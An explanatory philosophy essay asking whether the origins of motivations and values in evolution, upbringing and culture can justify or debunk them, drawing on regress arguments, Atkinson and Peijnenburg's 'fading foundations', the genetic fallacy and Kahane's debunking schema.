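# Where motivations come from, and whether their history can justify them

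## The argument that a motivation's history cannot settle its worth

A motivation is a state that moves someone to act, such as a desire, an urge or a concern for another person. Every motivation has a history, which includes the person's upbringing and culture and the natural selection that shaped human genes. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that history bears on whether the motivation is a good one to have. The Greek thinker Xenophanes tried to trouble people whose gods looked human by remarking that horses, if they could paint, would paint their gods as horses. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, calls the modern form of this worry "genealogical anxiety", the fear that our beliefs and values will lose their standing once we learn what caused them. Evolutionary biology has added considerably to this anxiety.

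One argument is that anyone who judges a motivation by its origin must also judge that origin, and then the origin's own origin, with no obvious place to stop. If that is right, nobody can condemn or vouch for a motivation based on its history alone.

The argument requires two more terms. A value is a lasting motivation that the person also treats as a standard for judging actions and other motivations. A smoker's craving moves him to act, but it is not one of his values if he would gladly be rid of it. An evaluative belief is a belief that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth wanting. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, groups desires, unreflective tendencies and evaluative judgements together as "evaluative attitudes", which suits an argument about all of them. For other purposes the differences matter. Unlike a belief, a craving cannot be false,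 so a history that casts doubt on a belief may not count against a craving.

### Explaining and justifying

Explaining a motivation means giving its causes, while justifying it means giving good reasons for having it or acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may be a good idea because it will reduce child obesity, but ministers may have introduced it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The shareholdings explain the tax but don't affect whether it is a good idea. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

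The psychologist William James (1902) made the same distinction for states of mind in general. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, he separated the question of how something came about from the question of what it is worth, and held that neither answer follows directly from the other. Korsgaard (1992) argues in *The Sources of Normativity* that the second question becomes urgent when morality demands something hard. A soldier about to give up his life may know how he came to feel bound to do it and still want to know whether the demand is justified. Korsgaard calls this the "normative question".

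### A parent and a stranger's child

Suppose a mother spends three thousand pounds on straightening her daughter's teeth, even though she knows that the same money, sent to the right charity, would spare another child a serious illness. Knowing this makes her a little uneasy.

When a mother hears her daughter cry out, she gets to her feet before she has thought about it, and the pull she feels is a motivation. She would think less of a father who gave his son's interests no more weight than a stranger's, so her partiality is also a value. She also believes that parents have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, an evaluative belief that Street lists among those that recur across times and cultures.

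The most immediate source of the pull she feels is in her own body. James reported, as a working hypothesis of the psychology of his day, that every state of mind depends on some bodily process, so some mechanism in her brain underlies the pull. That mechanism developed as she grew up with parents who put her first and praised her for looking after her little brother. Her parents belonged to a culture in which each household raises its own children and the neighbours talk about those who neglect theirs. Street thinks that influences such as culture and upbringing, rather than genes, probably account for most of the variation in whether people accept a fully worded judgement of this kind.

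Genes act at a more primitive level, on what Street calls "basic evaluative tendencies". These need no language. A bird may feel some pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may experience a threat to its young as calling for a response. On Street's account, inherited differences helped to make such tendencies stronger in some individuals than in others through much of our evolutionary history, and the ability to put them into words, step back and question them came late. The most remote part of this explanation is kin selection, in which genes that incline an animal to help its relatives become more common because those relatives are likely to carry copies of the same genes. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, in Nautilus, applies this to parents, saying that ancestors who cared for their children left more copies of their genes behind.

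This story simplifies the causes. The process in the mother's brain goes on while she has the feeling, whereas her childhood ended decades ago, and genes and culture act together rather than one after the other. The causes form a branching tree more than a line. Street also acknowledges that the evolutionary part is speculative in its details. None of this undermines the argument, which relies only on the claim that behind each cause there is another.

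### The argument in six steps

1. Every motivation has causes outside itself.
2. To judge a motivation good or bad by its causes, one must first judge those causes.
3. Those causes have causes too, and judging them by the same method means judging their causes in turn.
4. This series of judgements has no end, or it ends in something that is neither good nor bad, or it stops at a standard that the person judging already holds.
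5. An endless series never yields a verdict. A cause that is neither good nor bad has no worth to pass on. Where a standard stops the series, the verdict rests on the standard as well as on the history.
6. So history alone cannot settle whether a motivation is good or bad.

The claim that every motivation has outside causes is the least controversial part of the argument. It does not require that those causes determine what a person will do, so someone who believes firmly in free choice can accept that the mother's fondness for her daughter has outside causes.

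The demand that we judge the causes first is easier to reject. If a cult leader has planted in a follower the wish to hand over her savings, we condemn the wish without asking who brought up the cult leader. But we can stop there only because we already think manipulation is a bad way to acquire a wish, and that standard does not come from the wish's history. If anything, the demand is too weak, because judging a cause does not by itself settle the worth of its effect. A man may be gentle with his children because his own father was brutal, and his gentleness is no worse for it. We also need a principle connecting the worth of causes to the worth of what they produce. James made this point against doctors who dismissed religious feeling as a symptom of bad nerves. He thought the dismissal was arbitrary without a worked-out theory of which bodily changes go with which spiritual values.

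Philosophers dispute whether an endless series is always a defect, and *The Regress Problem* describes some who think that infinite chains of reasons are less troublesome than they look. People who think about evolution worry more that the series ends in something neutral. The debunkers whom FitzPatrick describes regard natural selection as "morally blind", an idea older than Darwin. Korsgaard recounts that the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that human actions, considered as physical motions, are morally indifferent in themselves. But an indifferent source does not make whatever comes from it worthless, because a neutral cause has no more badness to pass on than goodness.

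A series that ends in God also stops at a standard that somebody already holds. A religious reader will object that the list leaves out the possibility that the series ends in something good, because God made parents love their children. Korsgaard observes that the older religious outlook did seem to support ethics in this way, by giving human life a purpose. But the believer still has to judge that God is good and that the purpose deserves to be served. Karl Popper's *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* quotes Immanuel Kant as saying that even if a deity revealed himself to you, you would have to judge whether you may worship him.

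In practice, most disputes about origins end at the same point, which is that we can't examine a value without relying on others. Street argues that when we reflect on our values, we always hold some evaluative judgements fixed, at least for the moment, while we examine others.

### What would follow

If the argument works, it counts against both critics and defenders who appeal to a motivation's history. A critic tells the mother that she favours her daughter only because her genes incline her to. An admirer tells her that a mother's love is natural and has proved itself over a million years. Neither has yet given her a reason to pay the orthodontist or to cancel the appointment. James saw the same symmetry in religion. Believers had long vouched for visions by claiming a supernatural origin, and doctors used the same method to discredit them when they attributed Saint Paul's vision to epilepsy.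 He added that the doctors' method, applied evenly, would discredit the atheist's opinions as well as the Methodist's, since both depend on the state of the liver.

This argument does not justify the mother's preference. She still needs to explain why her daughter's teeth should come before the sick child. She might say that her daughter depends on her in a way no stranger does, or that a world without such attachments would be a poor one. These reasons address the preference's worth rather than its history, and they may or may not be good enough.

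How much the argument rules out depends on which of two conclusions people draw from it. One is that origins are never relevant to worth. Popper came close to this view, though he was writing about knowledge rather than value. He imagined a reader who doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning early to London. A sensible reader would ring the Prime Minister's office. A reader who insisted on tracing the report to its source would have to ask who took the telephone call at the newspaper and how that person knew the caller was an official, and every answer would raise more questions. Popper concluded that a claim's origin has little bearing on its truth, except for claims about history, since checking those often means checking their sources.

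Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, had made a similar distinction in a 1938 book between how a theory is discovered and how it is justified. Srinivasan points out that Reichenbach had a personal stake in this distinction. The Nazis were condemning theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin", and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. It is easy to sympathise with the view that a theory should be judged without regard to its author's ancestry.

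However, the six steps support only the weaker conclusion that a motivation's origins are never sufficient to settle its worth. Where a standard stops the series, the verdict depends on both the standard and the history, and the history can be decisive. James used the Bible as an example. The facts about how people wrote it count heavily against it if a true revelation must be free of human error and local passion, but they do it no harm if a revelation may be the honest record of great souls in a crisis.

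This also explains why learning a motivation's history can change what a person is willing to do. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, suggested that politicians had invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard grants that this might be a reasonable account of how moral practices arose, but says that our commitment to them would not survive our believing it. The blog post *normativity and motivation* (2017) quotes a harder case from her later book. Someone risking his life to hide Jews from the Nazis learns that his sense of duty comes from an instinct to preserve the species. He may well ask why he should die for the species that produced the Nazis. In both cases, the discovery can weaken the person's motivation because of something he already cares about, such as not being a politician's tool. Someone who cared only that the Jews in the house should live could learn the same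 biological explanation and continue hiding them.

Srinivasan mentions an apparent exception even to the weaker conclusion. If a belief came from an all-knowing deity who never lies, its origin alone would show that it was true. But if the belief is evaluative, calling the deity truthful implies that whatever it calls good is good, so the description of the belief's origin already includes a standard for judging it.

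Origins seem to matter most when something is hard to check directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* contrasts two cases. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which is no reason to distrust the idea forever. When the computer Deep Blue recommends a chess move, we cannot search the possible continuations ourselves, so we trust the move because we know how the program arrived at it. Much of the disagreement is about which case a value more resembles. No outside authority can tell the mother whether she may put her daughter first, and Street holds that she can test the value only against her other values and the plain facts. FitzPatrick is more hopeful about what such reasoning can achieve, but still thinks that evolutionary stories can show where to look for distortions. His example is our habit of favouring our own group, which is uncomfortably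 close to what the mother is doing.

### Three separate questions

Complaints about where a motivation came from often mix up three questions. Is the motivation justified, meaning that there are good reasons to have it and act on it? Is it the person's own? Is the person responsible for having it, so that others may fairly praise or blame them?

Whether a motivation is justified, whether it is a person's own, and whether the person is to blame for it are questions that can have different answers. Imagine a woman who feels nothing for her newborn and takes a drug that makes her devoted to him overnight. Her devotion may be amply justified, since the baby needs it, even though she wonders whether it is really hers. A factory owner promotes his son over better candidates, and he has thought it through and stands by it wholeheartedly. His preference is as much his own as anyone's, but it is hard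 to justify. A man who grew up in a feud may have learnt to hate the children in the next valley before he could read. His hatred is unjustified and may by now be thoroughly his own, but that does not settle whether he is to blame for it. Some philosophers would say that he cannot be, because ultimate responsibility would require him to be responsible for being the way he is.

The six-step argument concerns justification. Even if a wish's history cannot show that the wish is bad, it may still be a good reason to doubt that the wish is yours, for example if a hypnotist planted it. So when somebody tells the mother that her love for her daughter is only a product of her genes, she should ask what he means. He may mean that she is wrong to put her daughter first, that the love is not really hers, or that she deserves no credit for it. Showing that her partiality is justified would not answer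 either of the last two complaints.

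## Endless causes and endless reasons

The argument that history cannot settle a motivation's worth depends on a series with no obvious end, and there are two such series. If someone asks why the mother puts her daughter first, one answer traces the causes back from her brain to natural selection. This is the causal regress, in which each cause of a motivation has a further cause. She might also answer that her daughter depends on her. If someone then asks why dependence matters, she needs another reason. This is the regress of reasons, in which each reason for a value needs a further reason.

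People use "why" to ask about both causes and reasons, so the two are easy to confuse. Earlier causes exist whether or not anyone asks about them, as a person's great-grandmother had a mother even if nobody wondered about her. But a reason needs a further reason only if it is fair to ask for one, and philosophers disagree about whether it always is.

The causal regress is probably not infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, we have good evidence that time began with the Big Bang. An endless series of earlier events would fit into a finite past only if the gaps between them shrank without limit, and there may be a shortest time in which anything can change. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, accept the same point about the ancestry of bacteria, which leads back to simpler forms of life, then lifeless matter, then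 an exploding star.

So "infinite" is a loose word for the series of causes. The argument depends on there being no privileged stopping point. Someone tracing the mother's affection could stop at her parents, at the first mammals or at the Big Bang, and nothing in the history shows that worth begins at any of these points.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

A regress is vicious if it prevents us from explaining or justifying what we set out to explain or justify, and harmless otherwise. The whole numbers form a regress because every number has a successor, but it is harmless because we can know that seven comes after six without reaching a last number.

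The encyclopedia illustrates a vicious regress with a bag of sugar. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna. Breanna had none either, so she borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If someone in the chain already had sugar, Anne's bag came from them. But if the borrowing never ends, Anne has gained a bag that nobody has lost, and its existence is unexplained.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree with the philosopher Daniel Nolan that no single test separates vicious regresses from harmless ones. They find a useful clue in Thomas Aquinas and other medieval philosophers, who distinguished two ways in which causes can follow one another. When a man pushes a stick and the stick pushes a stone, the stick moves the stone only because something is moving the stick. Such a series needs a first mover. In the other kind of series, Abraham fathers Isaac and Isaac fathers Jacob.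 Isaac needed Abraham in order to exist, but once he existed he could father Jacob without Abraham's help. The medieval philosophers thought that a series like this could go back for ever without harm, although it is hard to say exactly how it differs from the series with the stick and the stone.

The history of a motivation is mostly like a family line. A mother whose parents shaped her still gets up when her daughter cries out, even if both parents are dead. We can also explain how they shaped her without first explaining how they acquired their own affections. The causal regress is therefore harmless as an explanation.

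It does not create a regress of reasons by itself either. That takes the further principle that a motivation has only the worth its causes pass on to it. The philosopher Bob Hale calls an explanation "transmissive" when it passes on a feature that the earlier item already has. If worth is transmissive, it behaves like Anne's sugar, because every cause lends it but none has any of its own. Tracing the causes can then explain a motivation perfectly well, but it is a hopeless way to judge one. Galen Strawson describes a similar regress for responsibility, in which people would have to have created themselves to be responsible.

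The obvious remedy is to give up the principle. If the worth of the mother's partiality depends on how it helps her daughter and harms the sick child, it doesn't matter how far back the causes go. A separate article, also called *Infinite Regress Arguments*, distinguishes arguments that use a regress to refute a universal claim from arguments that use one to show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. This distinction helps to show the limits of the six-step argument, which rules out one solution, judging by origins alone, and leaves the others open.

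### Does explaining each member explain the series?

A critic might say that even the explanation is incomplete, because tracing the mother's devotion to her parents' devotion, and theirs to their parents', doesn't explain why there is any such devotion at all.

David Hume argued that if each part of a chain is caused by the part before it, nothing is left to explain (quoted in Cain 2008, *The Hume–Edwards Principle*). He compared treating the parts as a whole to uniting several counties into one kingdom, an arbitrary act of the mind that changes nothing in the world. Paul Edwards defended the same view in 1959 with an example that the philosophy blog exapologist (2012) reproduces. In it, five people are in New York, and we know why each of them is there. One, for instance, is a private detective whose agency has told him to watch another. Edwards thought it absurd to then ask why the group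 is in New York.

The main objection is that we can explain every member of an endless series and still not know why the series is of one kind rather than another. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before makes it active. Either all are active or all are passive, and nothing inside the row determines which. The same is true of an endless line of mothers, each devoted to her children because her own mother was devoted to her. We could explain every step equally well in a line of indifferent mothers, each indifferent because her own mother was. To explain why the devoted line exists, we need a fact beyond each mother's influence on her daughter, such as that neglected children more often died.

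Edwards's example hides this difficulty because its explanations refer to something outside the group of five people, the detective agency. Ricki Bliss, who has written about regresses in which each thing depends on another, offers a fairer version of Hume's point. In her version, the explanation of each member is good as far as it goes, and the regress is vicious only for someone who wants to know why there are any such things at all. People who study the evolution of parental care do want to know that, and they are right not to accept a list of mothers as an answer. But even a complete explanation of the whole line of mothers would not settle whether this mother should pay the orthodontist.

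### Stop, circle or go on for ever

She needs reasons for that, and the problem with reasons is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic, recorded it, and scholars usually credit it to Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century AD. Anyone who has to give a reason for each reason can only stop at a claim without a reason, return to a claim already used, or go on for ever. The sceptics thought that none of these justifies anything and concluded that we should suspend judgement. They thought we could still act by following custom and natural inclination. A sceptical mother would pay the orthodontist, as her neighbours do, without claiming to be justified.

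Foundationalists accept the first option. They hold that some claims are justified without support from other claims, and that all other justified claims rest on these. Aristotle thought it a mistake to demand a proof of everything. Similarly, he argued that if we wanted each thing only for the sake of something else, all desire would be "futile and vain", so there must be a highest good that we want for itself.

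The mother might stop at the claim that it is bad for a child to suffer. A sceptic will ask why she stops there. If she can answer, she has not really stopped, and if she cannot, her choice looks arbitrary. The man who grew up in a feud can stop just as firmly at the claim that a family must avenge its dead. His case shows that a firmly held claim can be false, but it does not show that the two claims are equally bad places to stop. Her more pressing difficulty is that her claim applies to the sick child as well as to her daughter. It explains why teeth and illness matter, but not why her daughter's teeth should come first.

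Coherentists accept something like a circle, though few defend arguing from one claim to a second and straight back. Laurence Bonjour holds that justification applies first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system. On this view, the mother would ask how well her partiality fits with what she thinks about friendship, promises and the needs of children. Her unease about the sick child would count as evidence against it. This is close to Street's picture of reflection, in which we examine some values while holding others fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a related kind of circularity for minds that can examine their own reasoning only by using it.

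The standard objection to treating coherence as justification is that false claims can easily be coherent too. Bertrand Russell pointed out that Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, yet we could invent a consistent set of claims in which he was hanged for murder. The problem may be worse for values, because a code of honour, loyalty and revenge can be more coherent than the mixed feelings of a decent parent who wants to be fair to everybody and also wants to buy her daughter a brace.

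Peter Klein accepts the last option. His view, infinitism, is that reasons are endless and never repeat. In *Infinitism*, he presents it as a rival solution to the same problem. Atkinson and Peijnenburg set out the two principles it follows from. The first is that a claim must not appear among the reasons for its own reasons, which rules out circles. The second is that every reason must have a further reason available, which rules out arbitrary stops.

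The usual reply is that nobody can hold infinitely many reasons in mind. Klein answers that a reason can be available to someone who has never thought of it. Most people have never considered that 366 and 71 make 437, but they can work it out when they need to. Actual conversations still end because, as he puts it, "We get tired. We have to eat." On this view, the mother should give as many reasons as the occasion demands and treat the last one as still open to question.

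This is a fair description of how thoughtful people defend their values. But while there are always new sums in arithmetic, it is far from clear that there are always new reasons for parental partiality. After a mother has mentioned her daughter's dependence on her and the value of close attachments, she will probably start repeating herself.

If each reason gets its justification from the next, an endless chain of reasons never produces any justification, just as an endless line of people borrowing sugar from one another never produces any sugar. Klein denies that reasons pass on justification. He thinks one claim can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable. Both claims must be justified, but neither inherits its justification. Whether an endless chain can then justify a claim depends on what happens to the probabilities along it.

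### Chains of probable links

For a long time philosophers thought that an endless chain of reasons could not make a claim probable. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." He reasoned that if a claim is probable only given a second claim, which is probable only given a third, and so on, we must multiply fractions together for ever, and the product shrinks to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same argument in 1948.

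Hans Reichenbach saw that the calculation wrongly left out the possibility that a claim is true even if the claim supporting it is false. Russell admitted the error in a letter. Lewis still disagreed, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a regress could give a probability other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so. Peijnenburg answered the challenge in *Infinitism Regained* (2007), and developed the answer with Atkinson in their book.

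Their main example is a bacterium that may have inherited a trait from its mother, but the mathematics works equally well for a family. Let E0 be the claim that a certain mother is devoted to her children, E1 the claim that her own mother was, E2 the claim that her grandmother was, and so on back. Let a be the probability that a woman is devoted if her mother was, and b the probability that she is devoted if her mother was not. Suppose that both stay the same in every generation, with a greater than b. Then

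P(E0) = aP(E1) + b(1 − P(E1)) = b + (a − b)P(E1).

We do not know P(E1), but the same rule applies to it, so P(E1) = b + (a − b)P(E2). Putting this into the first equation gives

P(E0) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²P(E2).

If we go back n generations in this way, we get

P(E0) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿP(En).

Only the last term depends on the remote ancestor. Since a − b is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero as n grows, and P(En) cannot be more than 1, so the last term vanishes. The terms that remain form a geometric series, whose sum is

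P(E0) = b / (1 − a + b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.2 / 0.3, or 2/3. We found the probability that the mother is devoted without assuming anything about a first ancestor. The table gives P(E0) if we do assume something about one particular ancestor.

| Generations back | P(E0) if that ancestor was not devoted | P(E0) if she was | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
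| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.001 |

The mother's own mother makes a large difference, but an ancestor ten generations back can shift the result by only 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". How quickly the influence fades depends on the gap between a and b. When they set a to 0.99 and b to 0.04, the starting point can still move the answer from about 0.35 to 0.91 with ten links in between, and its influence becomes small only after more than fifty links.

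The foundations do not fade at all if a = 1 and b = 0, so that every daughter is exactly like her mother. Then a − b and all its powers are 1, and P(E0) = P(E1) = P(E2) all the way back. The formula for the limit becomes 0/0, which has no value, so the probability depends entirely on a first ancestor whom we never reach. Anne's sugar is an example of this case, because each person has a bag to pass on if the next person has one, and otherwise has nothing. Something similar happens if a and b vary along the chain and approach 1 and 0 quickly enough. Lewis's result is a different special case, in which b is 0 but a is less than 1. The probability then does fall to zero, because devotion can die out in the family and never start again.

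### What this can do for a value

The result refutes Lewis, but critics doubt that it shows how an endless chain of reasons could justify anything. The calculation still needs values for a and b, and Thorn points out in *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* that a person who knew them could deduce the answer of 2/3 in a few steps. Her justification would come from those two figures rather than from an endless series of ancestors, and a foundationalist could say that the figures rest on basic beliefs. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* makes the broader objection that Peijnenburg and Atkinson do not address the traditional regress problem at all.

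Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities come from observation. For example, researchers can count how many daughters of mutated bacteria are also mutated. Anyone who doubts the count can ask for support for it, and that support may form another chain that fades in the same way. The two philosophers don't object to a foundationalist who gives conditional probabilities this role, as long as he accepts that the influence of the chain's far end fades. This concession seems right, though it brings their view much closer to foundationalism than their talk of infinite chains suggests.

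In *Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014), Podlaskowski and Smith imagine Carl, who can do any calculation with conditional probabilities but cannot understand some of the claims whose probabilities he calculates. They argue that Carl has no reasons, however good his arithmetic is. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl, since they think raising a claim's probability is necessary but not sufficient for justifying it.

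The difficulty is more fundamental for values. In the family example, 2/3 is the probability that the mother has a certain motivation, which is no evidence that the motivation is good. Hatred in a feuding family could pass down with the same odds, and the calculation would still give 2/3.

We could try to fix this by replacing the motivation with an evaluative belief. E0 would then be the claim that the mother ought to put her daughter first, and E1 the claim that a child's dependence creates special duties. But nobody can count the cases in which partiality turned out to be right, as a laboratory counts bacteria. Choosing 0.9 and 0.2 would require evaluative judgements, so the calculation would assume the kind of standard it was supposed to supply. Even if the fix worked for the belief, it would not work for the desire the mother feels when her daughter cries out, because a desire is neither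 true nor false and so has no probability of being true.

The calculation is more useful as a description of how motivations pass down a family. If devotion is inherited with anything like these odds, a founding ancestor's character has almost no bearing on whether the mother is devoted today. The values of a and b still matter, and they depend on what happens in every generation, such as how parents treat their children and which children survive. A critic who dislikes where the mother's partiality came from would therefore do better to object to that process than to its distant beginning.

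## When the origin of a belief counts against it

The mother's belief that she ought to put her daughter first can be true or false. A critic can therefore question it by looking at how she came to hold it, because some ways of forming beliefs lead to the truth more often than others. Yet students of logic learn that judging a belief by its origin is a mistake, called the genetic fallacy after "genesis" rather than genes.

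### The genetic fallacy and its exceptions

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why the textbooks object to judging a belief by its origin. Whether the cat is on the mat doesn't depend on whether the person who believes it is a priest or a convict, or on whether he believes it because he looked or because something hit him on the head. Klement also imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive is no evidence that the position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, we might admire her courage, but it would be no evidence that she was right.

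However, if a man with good eyesight saw the cat in daylight from a few feet away, we can infer from how he formed his belief that it is very probably true. Klement accepts any argument that traces a belief to a process that is usually right. It is much harder to argue from a belief's origin that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence that it is false. The process would have to be wrong more often than right, like a teenager's policy of believing the opposite of whatever his parents believe, and such processes are rare.

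Klement's other exception matters more for values. People sometimes argue that a moral belief must be true because so many people share it, and the best explanation for their agreement is that we can somehow perceive moral truths. This argument depends on where the belief came from, so a critic may answer it with a different explanation, such as social pressure or economic interest. If the critic's explanation is better, the belief may still be true, but its popularity no longer supports it.

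In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a belief's original cause from all the support it has now. Kekulé got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that it would not matter if he had got it from a fraudulent medium. On this view, the fallacy is treating a belief's origin as decisive when there is other evidence to look at.

Yudkowsky adds that people change their minds less readily than they think and find support everywhere for ideas they already have. He therefore advises us to reconsider everything we learnt from a source once we stop trusting it. We should be suspicious if all of it seems to survive, but we should not simply adopt the opposite views. His example is people who no longer believe that God wrote the Bible but still find it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. This seems too harsh on some of them. A former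 believer who still thinks murder is wrong has plenty of reasons that don't depend on the Bible. The advice applies better to a rule if the Bible's authority was the only reason anyone ever gave her for it.

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that there is a genetic fallacy. If you draw a marble from an urn in which 90% of the marbles are white, you have good reason to think yours is white before you look at it. If you then see that it is black, what you see outweighs what you knew about the urn. McBrayer and Klement disagree mostly about whether to keep the word "fallacy". Both think a belief's origin is evidence about the belief, which better evidence can outweigh.

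### Off-track causes

A debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because of how it was caused. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. *Causal premise.* A certain process explains why this person believes the claim.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process is off-track.
3. So the person's belief in the claim is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs that is not sensitive to whether they are true. Tossing a coin is the simplest example, but most off-track processes are not random. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. On some theories of justification, her belief in his merits is justified as long as she doesn't know this about herself. But Kahane thinks that on any plausible theory, her belief is no longer justified once somebody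 has pointed this out to her.

She then has undermining evidence, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. McBrayer explains the difference with a petrol gauge that reads "full". If a friend finds that the wire between the gauge and the tank has been cut, you should stop believing that the tank is full, but you have no reason to think it is empty. If he finds instead that the factory fitted the float upside down, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, you should expect to run out of petrol.

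Nearly all debunking arguments about values are of the cut-wire kind, so they can show that a belief is unjustified but not that it is false. They can also work against both sides of a dispute. Kahane cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that we may think as we do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. An opponent could look for an equally unflattering explanation of Singer's own views. If both explanations were right, neither side would be justified, though one side might still be correct.

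The causal premise is easier to assert than to establish, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause exclude any causes that do track the truth.

To show when a belief's origin counts against it, Kahane uses a medical speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. The disease does not count against Marx's views if it only drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or if it gave him the idea but good reasons he found later kept him convinced. It does count against them if it also explains why those reasons looked good to him, because he would then have been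 rationalising. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened, and Kahane calls the historical explanations that Singer and Nietzsche offer sketchy speculations at best.

In Marx's case this hardly matters, because we can read his arguments and judge them for ourselves. But some beliefs have no arguments behind them. Most people who think that pain is bad in itself cannot derive this from anything else. They think about pain, and it seems bad. Kahane argues that origins matter most for beliefs like this, which rest only on an intuition. If the intuition is off-track, the belief has lost its only support. There is also little point in looking for other support, since we normally look for reasons for a view because something already suggests that it is true.

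Debunking is awkward for anyone who ends the regress of reasons with a claim that needs no further support, because those claims are the most exposed to it. If the mother defends her partiality by saying that her daughter depends on her, a critic has to show what is wrong with that reason, or that she finds it convincing only because of something unrelated to whether it is true. If she says that her partiality just seems right, the critic only has to explain why it would seem right to her whether or not it was.

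The epistemic premise has its own problem, because it isn't clear how broadly to describe the process that produces a belief. McBrayer discusses a supposed mental mechanism that makes people quick to sense other minds nearby, as when they hear rustling in the bushes. Some psychologists think that it also produces belief in gods. The mechanism is fairly reliable if we count all the times it has detected other humans, but very unreliable if we count only goblins, ghosts and the like. The same problem arises with upbringing. Parents teach their children that fire burns and that seven eights are fifty-six, so "what my parents taught me" is a good source overall, but "what my parents taught me about the family in the next valley" may be a terrible one. A debunker has to argue for the narrower description, rather than choose it because it gives the answer he wants.

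### The size of the effect

Bayes' theorem shows how much a conviction is worth as evidence. We multiply the odds that the claim is true by the probability of having the conviction if the claim is true, divided by the probability of having it if the claim is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(conviction if true) / P(conviction if false).

Suppose we have no other evidence about the claim and start with even odds, and that a person would be convinced of it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so learning that she is convinced raises the claim's probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. If her probability of being convinced of the claim when it is false were 0.10 instead, the ratio would be 9.5 and the claim's probability would rise to about 0.90. The table shows these two cases and two others.

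| P(conviction if true) | P(conviction if false) | Probability of the claim, given the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.655 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.514 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Her conviction is like a petrol gauge that works in the first row, has a cut wire in the third and has its float upside down in the last. She may feel equally sure in every row. The second row is a case that Kahane's schema leaves out, in which the conviction comes partly from an off-track cause and partly from sensitivity to the truth. Such a conviction is still weak evidence, so his requirement that there be no room for truth-tracking causes is better understood as one end of a scale.

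If the rest of her evidence makes the claim 0.80 probable, the odds before counting her conviction are 4 to 1. A reliable conviction would raise the probability to 0.97, and a nearly worthless one would raise it to 0.81. So if she discovers that hers is nearly worthless, her confidence should fall only from 0.97 to 0.81. The more other evidence she has, the less the discovery matters, and for benzene it hardly matters.

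The second probability is hard to estimate for values. We can test a petrol gauge on an empty tank, but we cannot observe a world where it is false that parents should favour their own children and count how many mothers believe it anyway. People who offer debunking arguments have to estimate the probability from a theory of where the belief came from.

### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are supposed to be true because of what the words mean, whereas synthetic truths also depend on how the world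 is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him because going to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses his story to ask when such discoveries should change our minds. She calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same influence can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped a woman's views on gay rights, but it has no bearing on whether they are correct. It does determine whether her belief about where she was born is true. All our beliefs have irrelevant influences, so we can't give up every belief that has one.

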